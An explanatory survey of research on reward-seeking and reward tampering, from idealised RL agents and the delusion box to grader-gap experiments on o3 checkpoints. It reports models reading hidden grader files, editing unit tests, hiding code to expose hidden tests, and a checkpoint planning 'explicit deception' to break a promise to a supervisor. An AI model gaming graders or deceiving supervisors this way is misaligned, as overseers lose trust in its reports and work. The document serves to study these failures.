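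Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can act only on lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate thousands of such new situations and train the agent to earn reward in each. This makes the comparison with evolution less reassuring, but designers might also use simulated situations to train an agent not to tamper.

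Another reply shows how a method that only adjusts a policy can still produce an agent that responds to reward while it acts. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) compares two networks that choose between a left and a right lever. One network has no input. It learns to choose the left lever, which gives reward, and keeps choosing it if the levers swap after training. The other network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and was trained on levers that sometimes swap. It changes levers after a few unrewarded choices, although its weights stay the same.

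The second network can learn to weigh evidence. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the odds against a recent swap are initially 1,000 to 1. A failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. Five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵, or 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not, so the network should change levers.

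*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) proposes that something similar happens in the brain. In this theory, learning driven by dopamine adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex, which creates a second learning algorithm in the region's activity. The second algorithm can respond to new rewards before the connections change.

This is a good reason not to infer from the training method alone that the trained agent can't pursue reward. It doesn't show that such an agent would choose reward over the task, because in the lever problem the two are the same. The network might use its reward history only as evidence about which lever works.

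Training on varied tasks might make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* (2026) mathematically models an agent that can either learn each task directly or reason about what its grader will reward. Knowing how to pick up rubbish helps little in a maze, but reasoning about what earns reward may help with both tasks. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is initially rare, provided it gives an advantage, carries over well between tasks, and training includes enough different tasks. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be.

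The post offers this as a hypothesis to test, and its model leaves out a lot. For instance, in the model, getting better at doing a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking approach to that task. A commenter notes that arithmetic skill probably also transfers between tasks, though it is not a form of reward-seeking. Turner had already conceded that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, but argued that it would select just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. Turner later accepted that language models weaken another part of the original argument, because they learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

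### What curiosity does to "never"

The objection that training can't reinforce tampering the agent has never tried depends heavily on how the agent explores. Turner accepts that if a robot hits the reward button by chance early in training, the reward will make it more likely to press the button again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do, and expects that by then the robot's other goals will give it a reason to leave the button alone.

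A curiosity reward makes this precaution less reliable. An agent that acts almost at random might take a billion steps to press a distant button. If the agent receives a bonus for new observations, the button becomes more attractive as everything else in the room becomes familiar. The agent may press it just to see what happens, without a theory about where its reward comes from or even a model of the button.

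Different curiosity rewards would encourage the paper experiment for different reasons. A visit count or random network distillation would reward seeing a new picture, prediction error would reward the unexpected result, and information gain would reward learning which hypothesis is right. If the agent considers the box and camera hypotheses equally likely, the expected information gain is 1 bit. If it gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance, the expected gain is only about 0.08 bits, but a designer who adds a curiosity reward still gives the agent an incentive to find out.

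The curiosity reward may need to lead the agent to tamper only once. After the agent has found that holding up a sheet showing a 1 brings a reward of 1, the task reward favours doing it again. This incentive would remain even if the curiosity weight were then lowered to zero. Curiosity leads another agent to a key in Montezuma's Revenge by the same mechanism.

Some count-based exploration bonuses, such as Strehl and Littman's, guarantee near-optimal behaviour in environments small enough to explore. Under that guarantee, an agent that can reach its reward button will learn to press it if pressing gives far more reward than the task. Turner points out that proofs of optimal behaviour generally assume very thorough exploration, and that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. That is a good reason not to apply the proofs to robots in the world.

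An agent could also learn through curiosity not to tamper. Most things it might put in front of a camera don't have a high number on them. If a blank sheet makes the program read 0, the agent loses 0.6, and a simple learner becomes less likely to cover the camera again. An agent that reasons about the result could instead infer that the reward depends on what is in front of the camera, and that a different sheet might earn more.

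An agent may also develop this kind of curiosity without a bonus. An interviewer suggests to Cohen that training would favour policies that investigate unusual parts of their situation, because they eventually outperform policies that don't. Cohen agrees, and regards such investigation as part of what makes an agent advanced. If so, leaving out the curiosity reward would delay the experiment with the paper but wouldn't rule it out.

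### Showing the agent its reward

In his 2019 post, Hubinger proposed a direct test of whether an agent follows a displayed reward or a goal it has already learned. Researchers would train the agent with the previous step's reward included in its observation. After training, they would change the displayed reward and measure how far the agent continued to pursue the old reward or switched to the new one.

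Suppose an agent earns 1 for each apple it picks and 0 for each pear, and a number on the screen shows what it just earned. At test time, the screen shows 1 after a pear and 0 after an apple. An agent that has learned to want apples should keep picking them, but one that follows the number should switch to pears after a few tries. The agent that follows the number needs some memory to switch, because the number appears only after each choice. Hubinger recommends a network design that can keep track of past rewards.

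The proposal includes two comparison agents. One would never see its reward, which would show how agents behave without the display. The other would see the reward for each available action in advance, so it could follow the display just by choosing the highest number. Researchers could also add noise to the display or replace the reward with some function of it.

The table gives Hubinger's reading of each outcome, except for the mixed result, together with another possible explanation.

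| Behaviour after the change | What it suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the old reward successfully | Training has built the goal into the network | The agent never needed the display in training and ignores it |
| Pursues the new reward successfully | The agent takes its goal from the display | The agent uses the display as evidence about the task |
| Does badly at both | The goal is also built in, but the change disrupts behaviour | The unfamiliar numbers confuse the network |
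| Earns some of each | The agent combines a learned goal with the display | It is slow to change its behaviour |

The result would depend strongly on the training tasks. If apples are always rewarded and pears never are, the agent can learn all it needs from the fruit, so training gives it no reason to follow the display. If the rewarded fruit changes from game to game, the agent has to use the display to do well, and will probably follow a false one. The two networks with levers differ in the same way. A single experiment could therefore show only the effects of one kind of training, not of reinforcement learning in general.

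In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai notes that "RL agent" can mean either a policy trained by a reinforcement learning algorithm or an agent that maximises expected reward. AIXI is designed to maximise reward, whereas DQN is just trained by reward and its network never receives the reward as input. Dai suggests the names "RL-trained agent" and "reward-maximizer", and thinks that an agent is less likely to become a reward-maximiser if it doesn't see its reward during training.

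This distinction explains much of the dispute between Cohen and Turner. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that treats its observations as information about its goal, while Turner asks what goals training would put into a network. Both arguments can be right about their own agents, but they conflict as predictions of what advanced training will produce. Hubinger's test is meant to address that question.

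No published study appears to have run the test exactly as Hubinger described it. Four years later, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) still listed it as a proposal and described experiments on such questions as scarce. The experiment with the lever-switching network comes closest, because the network follows a changing reward signal with fixed weights, but in that case the reward itself changes and the display stays accurate. The false scores in Amidar disrupted the agent's play, but none of them rewarded a different way of playing, so they couldn't show whether the agent would pursue a new goal.

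Even a complete version of the test wouldn't show whether an agent that switches to pears values the number on the screen or believes that the number indicates which fruit its designers want. To find out, researchers could add a lever that raises the number without picking any fruit, and let the agent learn what the lever does. They would also have to train the agent on tasks in which the number alone doesn't define success. An agent that then consistently chose the lever over the fruit would meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which requires preferring reward without the task to the task without reward.

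## Language models that look for what the grader rewards

Researchers asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. The prompt also included metadata, apparently left there by accident, about a grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an example of reward-seeking, in which a model chooses its actions by what it believes the grader rewards.

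The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, picked this transcript because it was clear, so it doesn't indicate how common such behaviour is. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tries to measure that.

### What takes the place of the score

A language model observes text, including its instructions, the files it opens and the output of programs it runs. When it trains on coding tasks, its reward often depends on unit tests, which are small programs that check whether its code gives the right results. The text can therefore contain information about reward, such as test results, the grading script, metadata about the grader, or hints in the task about what the grader will check. Test results are the closest to a displayed score, because they show success after the fact. A grading script can be more useful to the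 model, because it shows in advance what will earn reward.

This evidence concerns whether models pursue reward. None of it involves a curiosity reward or helps establish whether new or surprising text attracts them.

Some language models look for information about what the grader rewards. In one transcript, a model found a hidden file called grader.py and added unrelated code because the file checked for it. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that both an early and a late version of the o3 model searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. The models wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at satisfying it in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

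METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents' behaviour in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. In an earlier METR test that Højmark and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the task's hidden tests.

### Why a claim in the prompt is a poor test

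The easiest way to test for reward-seeking is to write in the prompt that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, then swap the two preferences and see whether the model switches styles. When Højmark and colleagues tried this on a model instructed to maximise the grader's reward above all else, the test reliably detected the reward-seeking. The versions of o3 they tested also shifted towards whatever style the prompt attributed to the grader.

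But a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. A model that cared about users would have written the same code, so the test couldn't distinguish between the two models.

The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the prompt. Models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt told them to consider each one. The o3 versions responded most strongly to preferences in the user's message, and GPT-5.5 to preferences in the developer's instructions. The later o3 version was worse at following instructions in general, which could have hidden an increase in reward-seeking.

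The researchers also doubt the prompt test because it didn't show the increase in reward-seeking they expected during training. This reason is less convincing, because an unexpected result doesn't by itself make a test wrong. Their other method did show an increase, but that supports their argument only if there are independent reasons to trust that method.

### How to compute the grader gap

The other method changes what the model believes before the test begins, so the prompt doesn't have to mention the grader at all. It works as follows:

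1. The researchers choose two coding styles that are equally correct. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a for-loop, which adds items one at a time, or with a comprehension, which does it in a single expression.
2. They choose an authority to oppose the grader. This is either the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
3. A language model writes about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another 4,600 in which the opposing authority prefers for-loops. The documents include news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They describe what each authority wants, but never how AI models behave, so that the model can't simply imitate an example.
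4. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
5. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates:

grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, opponent prefers loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, opponent prefers comprehensions)

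Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 of 100 tasks and the second in 40 of 100. The gap is 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either authority would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the opponent over the grader would have a negative gap.

A gap in percentage points is misleading when a model already uses one style almost all the time, because the rate has little room to change. To average over several styles, the researchers therefore use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. Rates of 70% and 40% differ by 30 points, a log-odds gap of about 1.25. Rates of 97% and 90% differ by only 7 points but have a similar log-odds gap, about 1.28.

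The setup includes an opposing authority because a model can apply its beliefs about one authority to another. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader prefers comprehensions might use them because it assumes users prefer them too. That assumption is harder to make if the model has also learned that users prefer for-loops.

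This resembles the test with an altered reward display that Hubinger proposed in 2019, but it changes the model's beliefs instead of the display.

### The gap during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of an o3 training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. From each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

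The average gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, against each other, so the later model had not simply become more responsive to everything it read about authorities.

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise. It was smaller and less certain on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. The researchers don't know why. They checked whether the later checkpoints just absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither explained the increase.

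What the models recalled affects how to interpret the gap, though. On the four task sets where the researchers checked, the models' written reasoning often mentioned the grader's preferences but almost never those of the other authorities. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. This is still reward-seeking by the researchers' definition, because beliefs about the grader changed the model's behaviour, but a model that recalls only the grader's preference hasn't knowingly chosen the grader over its developer.

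In a comment on the researchers' LessWrong post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one reader raises another possible problem: a company's leadership is unlikely to have a strong policy on quotation marks, so a model might find it easier to believe that a grader checks code style. The researchers accept that such differences could bias the size of the gap, but argue that they can't explain why it grew, because every checkpoint was given the same documents. A later checkpoint might be better at spotting implausible claims, but then the gap between users and leadership should probably have grown too.

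### Promises and false reports

Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

The model then had to finish a coding task that required an editing tool. To get permission to use the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

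| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and described its plan as "explicit deception". It promised not to use the tool, and then used it. This is a stronger example than the one with the quotation marks because the model considered both preferences.

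The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at about the same rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest. The large change came from believing the opposite, which led it to keep its promise in 91% of runs. It did so even though those documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so its honesty also came from following the grader.

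At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. This is a reason to compare the two copies with each other instead of with the original model.

In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. But the documents described situations much like those in the promise test, so it isn't clear how far the effect extends to less similar tasks.

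### Tests on models with a known aim

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. For instance, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points over users when the choice was between comprehensions and for-loops.

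On the three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to its training, which worked less well than the training of the other two versions, and note that gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before training. This is plausible, because training did move the gap towards users. But it means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which authority the model puts first.

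Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had trained two models on coding tasks with unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. This is reward hacking, or getting reward in a way the designer didn't intend. It can be a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, that involves no thought about the grader.

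Redwood's models nevertheless had larger grader gaps than the originals. For comprehensions on short Python problems, the average gap over the three opponents rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had separately reported that the gpt-oss-120b model learned to reward hack faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the result suggests that training had made the models more responsive to graders in general.

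The result for Kimi K2.5 is less certain. Against users alone, its gap rose from 0 to 7 points, but the researchers trained only one copy for each condition. When they repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points. Those five copies shared most of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably have varied more. The 53-point jump in gpt-oss-120b is much too large for this variation to explain. The documents were also about OpenAI, whose leadership is less relevant to a model from another company.

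### Grader awareness in system cards

Anthropic has looked for related behaviour in its Claude models and reported the results in system cards, which document its tests of each new model. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's tendency to reason about grading as a trend worth watching, but one that seemed to have "only modest behavioral effects".

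*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that monitors that read only a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Monitoring the model's internal activity avoids this problem, which the critique raises about other parts of the assessment. The critique also notes that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

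Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for the next model, again reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, not all of it written down. According to passages that a reader quotes in the comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, grader awareness was concentrated in certain coding tasks and was considerably higher where the grader was easy to exploit. In most cases the model seemed only to expect a grade, but in some it seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader.

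A model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked and still write what they believe. To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. The model then earned less reward in training and showed fewer of the habits that graders encouraged. These habits mostly concerned style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in bad behaviour. Making the training tasks look more like real use changed some of the same habits but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so other causes must also contribute.

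A model that thinks about its grader can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes a case in which a model might correctly recognise a safety test but fail it because it wrongly concludes that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

### From checkpoints to released models

The grader gap rose in a single training run of one model, at checkpoints that had no safety training, so a released model might behave differently. The same reader expects that good safety training would make a model side with its developer more often, but points out that gpt-oss-120b had safety training and still leaned towards the grader. Kimi K2.5 hardly leaned that way, with an average gap of 2 points before Redwood trained it, so released models seem to differ a good deal.

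Training a model on thousands of false documents could also change more than the intended beliefs. It sometimes made the models produce garbled text, which the researchers discarded. They didn't compare the models before and after this training on a wide range of unrelated prompts, so they can't rule out other side effects.

The method also works only if the model believes the documents. The researchers searched about 80,000 transcripts for signs of doubt and found one, in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was "a red herring". But a model could have doubts without writing them down. One of the researchers, replying to a reader, expects that false documents may stop working on more capable models, which would be better at noticing claims that don't fit with what they know. Developers could also train a model to detect such beliefs. The team has published its documents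 so that others can repeat the experiments.

Even an accurate grader gap wouldn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid retraining so that it can pursue another goal later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both motives as reward-seeking because they look the same while a grader is present, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the grader is gone. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, another LessWrong post, considers using honesty tests to tell the motives apart. But almost any mention of reward led the model it studied to reason at length about what the testers wanted it to think, and that reasoning would support nearly any interpretation.

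## Agents that can change their own observations

An Atari agent can't tamper with its score, because the joystick only lets it play the game. An agent with a wider choice of actions might be able to change what it sees, or the readings its reward is based on. Whether it would gain by doing so depends on what it maximises.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program, d, for the box. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

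o = d(oᵉ)

At first, the program passes observations to the agent unchanged. The agent can replace that program with one that shows a high score or a finished task, regardless of what is happening outside.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a simple example of an agent that can change its own observations. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent steps into a bucket, all the tomatoes look watered, although the plants haven't changed.

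Ring and Orseau compare four ideal agents, which update their beliefs perfectly and maximise expected utility. They differ in what gives them utility.

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its observation, from 0 to 1 | Displays a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations first meet the goal | Displays observations that meet the goal |
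| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Displays a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds by a distant future step | Does not keep using it |

Let P be the probability that the reward-seeking agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects from ordinary work. Using the box is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Working is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if those other worlds pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box once

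P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.6, the agent needs to be about 71% sure that the box exists before it switches from working to tampering. These assumptions favour working, so the agent might switch earlier. Exploration makes tampering more likely here because the agent becomes sure that the box exists by exploring.

For the goal-seeking agent, a goal reached after k steps is worth 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose three observations in a row would meet the goal, and producing them takes three steps with the box but eight without it. Using the box is then worth P · 2⁻³ and reaching the goal without it is worth 2⁻⁸, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. If faking the goal took as long as reaching it, the agent would gain nothing from the box.

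The prediction-seeking agent can have the box repeat a single picture forever. It would make few errors before doing so, because each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. If worlds with a box have a total initial probability of one in a thousand, the agent learns that it is in one of them after about 10 errors. If its particular world has an initial probability of one in a billion, learning the rest of the details could take about 30 errors.

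### Knowledge, surprise and a box with dice

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it initially assigned to its whole history of observations. If the possible worlds are deterministic, ρ(h) is the total initial probability of the worlds that fit the history, so the agent increases its utility by ruling worlds out.

Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, all with a delusion box, and each real observation rules out half of those that remain. After three observations, ρ is 1/8 and the utility is −1/8. If the agent has the box show a blank screen instead, it would see the same screen in all eight worlds, so ρ stays at 1 and the utility at −1. The agent may still try the box to learn how it works, but it gains nothing by continuing. Ring and Orseau argue this but don't prove it. Their argument strictly covers an agent that already knows its world,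 and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

They add that an agent rewarded for wrong predictions couldn't use the box to reward itself either, because it chose the program and can predict the output. But this depends on the program being deterministic. If the box could also produce random output, a surprise-seeking agent could use it to build its own noisy TV.

The knowledge-seeking agent in this form could too. A random choice among eight pictures divides ρ by eight at every step, while the real observations in the example only halve it. An agent rewarded for information gain would still decline, for the same reason it ignores noise elsewhere. An agent that predicts with a neural network might not need randomness, because a complicated deterministic program could produce pictures that its network can't learn to predict.

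Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent doesn't use the delusion box, but that doesn't make it useful, because its only task is to learn.

They also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a box already receives the maximum reward, so it can lose only its code, and it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It can replace just the reward and keep watching for danger, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations that would warn them of danger.

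### Utility computed from a model of the world

The reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents use the box because their utility depends only on their observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing utility from what the agent believes about the world. Hibbard's own dogs are an example. They are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares whether they actually are, rather than whether they appear to be.

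The agent first finds the most probable model, q, of everything it has done and seen. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history and z is one possible account of what the agent has not observed. The agent weights the utility of each account by its probability.

In Hibbard's main example, the world has three on/off variables. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly states the third. The variables normally follow a fixed cycle but have a 1% chance of departing from it at each step. With the box off, the agent can work out the hidden variable from what it has just seen. With the box on, it loses track of that variable. Its best guess would be right about 96% of the time on the seventh step with the box on, 72% on the seventieth and 50% on the seven-hundredth. Faking the two visible variables brings no utility, so the agent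 leaves the box off.

This protection lasts only while the agent needs accurate observations. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned the rules can predict everything without them, so its utility no longer gives it a reason to keep its observations accurate. Hibbard demonstrates the result in two small examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

Designers must also specify what matters before the agent has a model, which is harder. Hibbard suggests a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which works only if the agent's model contains something that matches John Smith and his health. Cohen's number-on-a-box argument concerns agents whose designers haven't managed to specify what matters and which must infer their goal from reward.

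Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that a bad one would cause simpler disasters first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. (Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats did in a 1954 experiment by pressing a bar that sent current into their brains.)

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that an agent has no direct reason to delude itself if its utility depends only on the world beyond the box. But it adds that an agent still learning what to value could have an indirect reason to use the box, which is to shift the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy.

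### Changing the rule or changing its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can change the reward function, for instance by editing the program that calculates reward. It can also change the information that the program receives, which is input tampering. A self-driving car does this if it exploits a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination.

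One method is to draw a diagram of the causal paths from an agent's actions to the reward it maximises. If no path runs through the reward function, the agent can't gain by changing that function. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper with the reward function, but it can't prove that one exists.

A grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates reward-function tampering. The designers want the agent to put diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. The agent can correct the reward function by visiting the user. It can also step on two special squares that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

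| Agent | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects pay and collects both | Tampers |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Protects mistakes from correction |
| Judges the future by its present reward function and ignores later changes to it | Neither tampers nor avoids the user, and collects diamonds | Doesn't prepare for corrections |
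| Tries to learn the intended reward from the user | Visits the user quickly and collects diamonds | Depends on the designer's assumptions about what the user's feedback means |
| Uses the reward function that the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds | May ignore corrections that the user wouldn't have made in that case |

At step k, an ordinary agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at each future step t. The two agents that judge by the present function instead maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), with the settings fixed as they are at step k. Changing the later settings therefore doesn't directly raise the total for these two agents. It can still affect what they do later, which is why the agent that plans for changes avoids the user.

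The guarantees assume that the reward function does not directly affect the world, which would be false if other agents could read it and use it to decide whether to cooperate. The guarantees also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the later settings. For every agent in the table except those that ignore later changes, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen next.

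A second grid illustrates input tampering. The agent sees four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. An ordinary agent covers its view with four fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

One remedy is to base reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If a fixed policy can do the task, the designer can reward only that policy. But if the designer could write down the policy, the agent wouldn't need to learn it.

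The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs. This works if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal the real diamonds. The agent must also ignore future changes to its predictive model, or it may have a reason to prevent the model from being improved.

The incentive to fake observations is weaker when the agent and the reward function share a camera, because faking them also blinds the agent. With separate cameras, the agent could fool the reward function and still see where it was going. Everitt and colleagues leave intrinsic rewards to future work. They analyse what an agent would gain by tampering, which doesn't show what an ordinary learning algorithm will do.

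### A reward that runs out

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested an intrinsic reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs, each between 0 and 1: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Every need starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount at each step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or changing a door resets the corresponding need to zero. The total drive is

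D = h_explore² + h_grasp² + h_open²

and the intrinsic reward is the drop in drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. At the start, D = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent a way to tamper. The action "done", which otherwise does nothing, set all three needs to zero. Taking it at the start gives an immediate reward of 0.75. This is what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering, because it changes the readings that the reward function uses but not the function itself.

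Repeated pressing can't earn more than that. Over a run of T steps, the undiscounted rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The terms in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The drive is never negative, so the total is at most D₀, or 0.75. With a discount rate γ, the total becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

which is also at most 0.75, because everything subtracted is zero or positive. For example, if the needs grow by 1/160 a step, sixteen steps raise each from 0 to 0.1 and the drive from 0 to 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 while this happens, and a press only gives it back. A noisy TV has no such limit.

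Metoyer trained agents with PPO on two MiniGrid tasks: DoorKey, the maze with a locked door, and KeyCorridor, where the agent needed a key to reach a ball. Success also brought a task reward close to 1, slightly less for slower solutions. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of recent attempts at the end of training. "Normalised" means that PPO rescaled, within each small batch of experience, its estimates of how good each action was.

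| Task and growth per step | Solved without the tampering action | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Overall, the agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the tampering action and in 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer had predicted that 6 of 20 agents would still solve KeyCorridor.

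With normalisation, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the intrinsic reward therefore helped when the agent had to earn it and hurt when the agent could reset its own needs.

A large enough penalty for each press led agents to solve the task again. In the slower-growing, normalised version of DoorKey, a penalty of 0.01 per press raised the number of solved runs from 1 to only 3 of 20. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 agents solved it, though they learned more slowly than agents without the tampering action. All 20 also solved it with a penalty of 1. Metoyer, who had expected only 3 successes at 0.1, tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty at which behaviour changes is uncertain.

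### A failure of the learner

These agents weren't following the best policy for their reward. A run that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. An agent that presses once and then solves a typical DoorKey maze in 17 steps earns 0.75 from the press and about 0.83 from the discounted task reward, for a total of roughly 1.55 after a small loss as its needs grow.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and replaying it with the real reward. At the growth rates used for the tampering experiments, the best solution tested involved pressing the button once or twice and always earned at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts. In a simplified version of the maze, where the best policy could be calculated exactly, tampering added only 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one.

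The DoorKey agents' choices remained almost random overall, so it would be misleading to say that they had learned to press the button. A random agent would press it on one step in seven, or 14%. The DoorKey agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and on 19% to 27% at the faster rate. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

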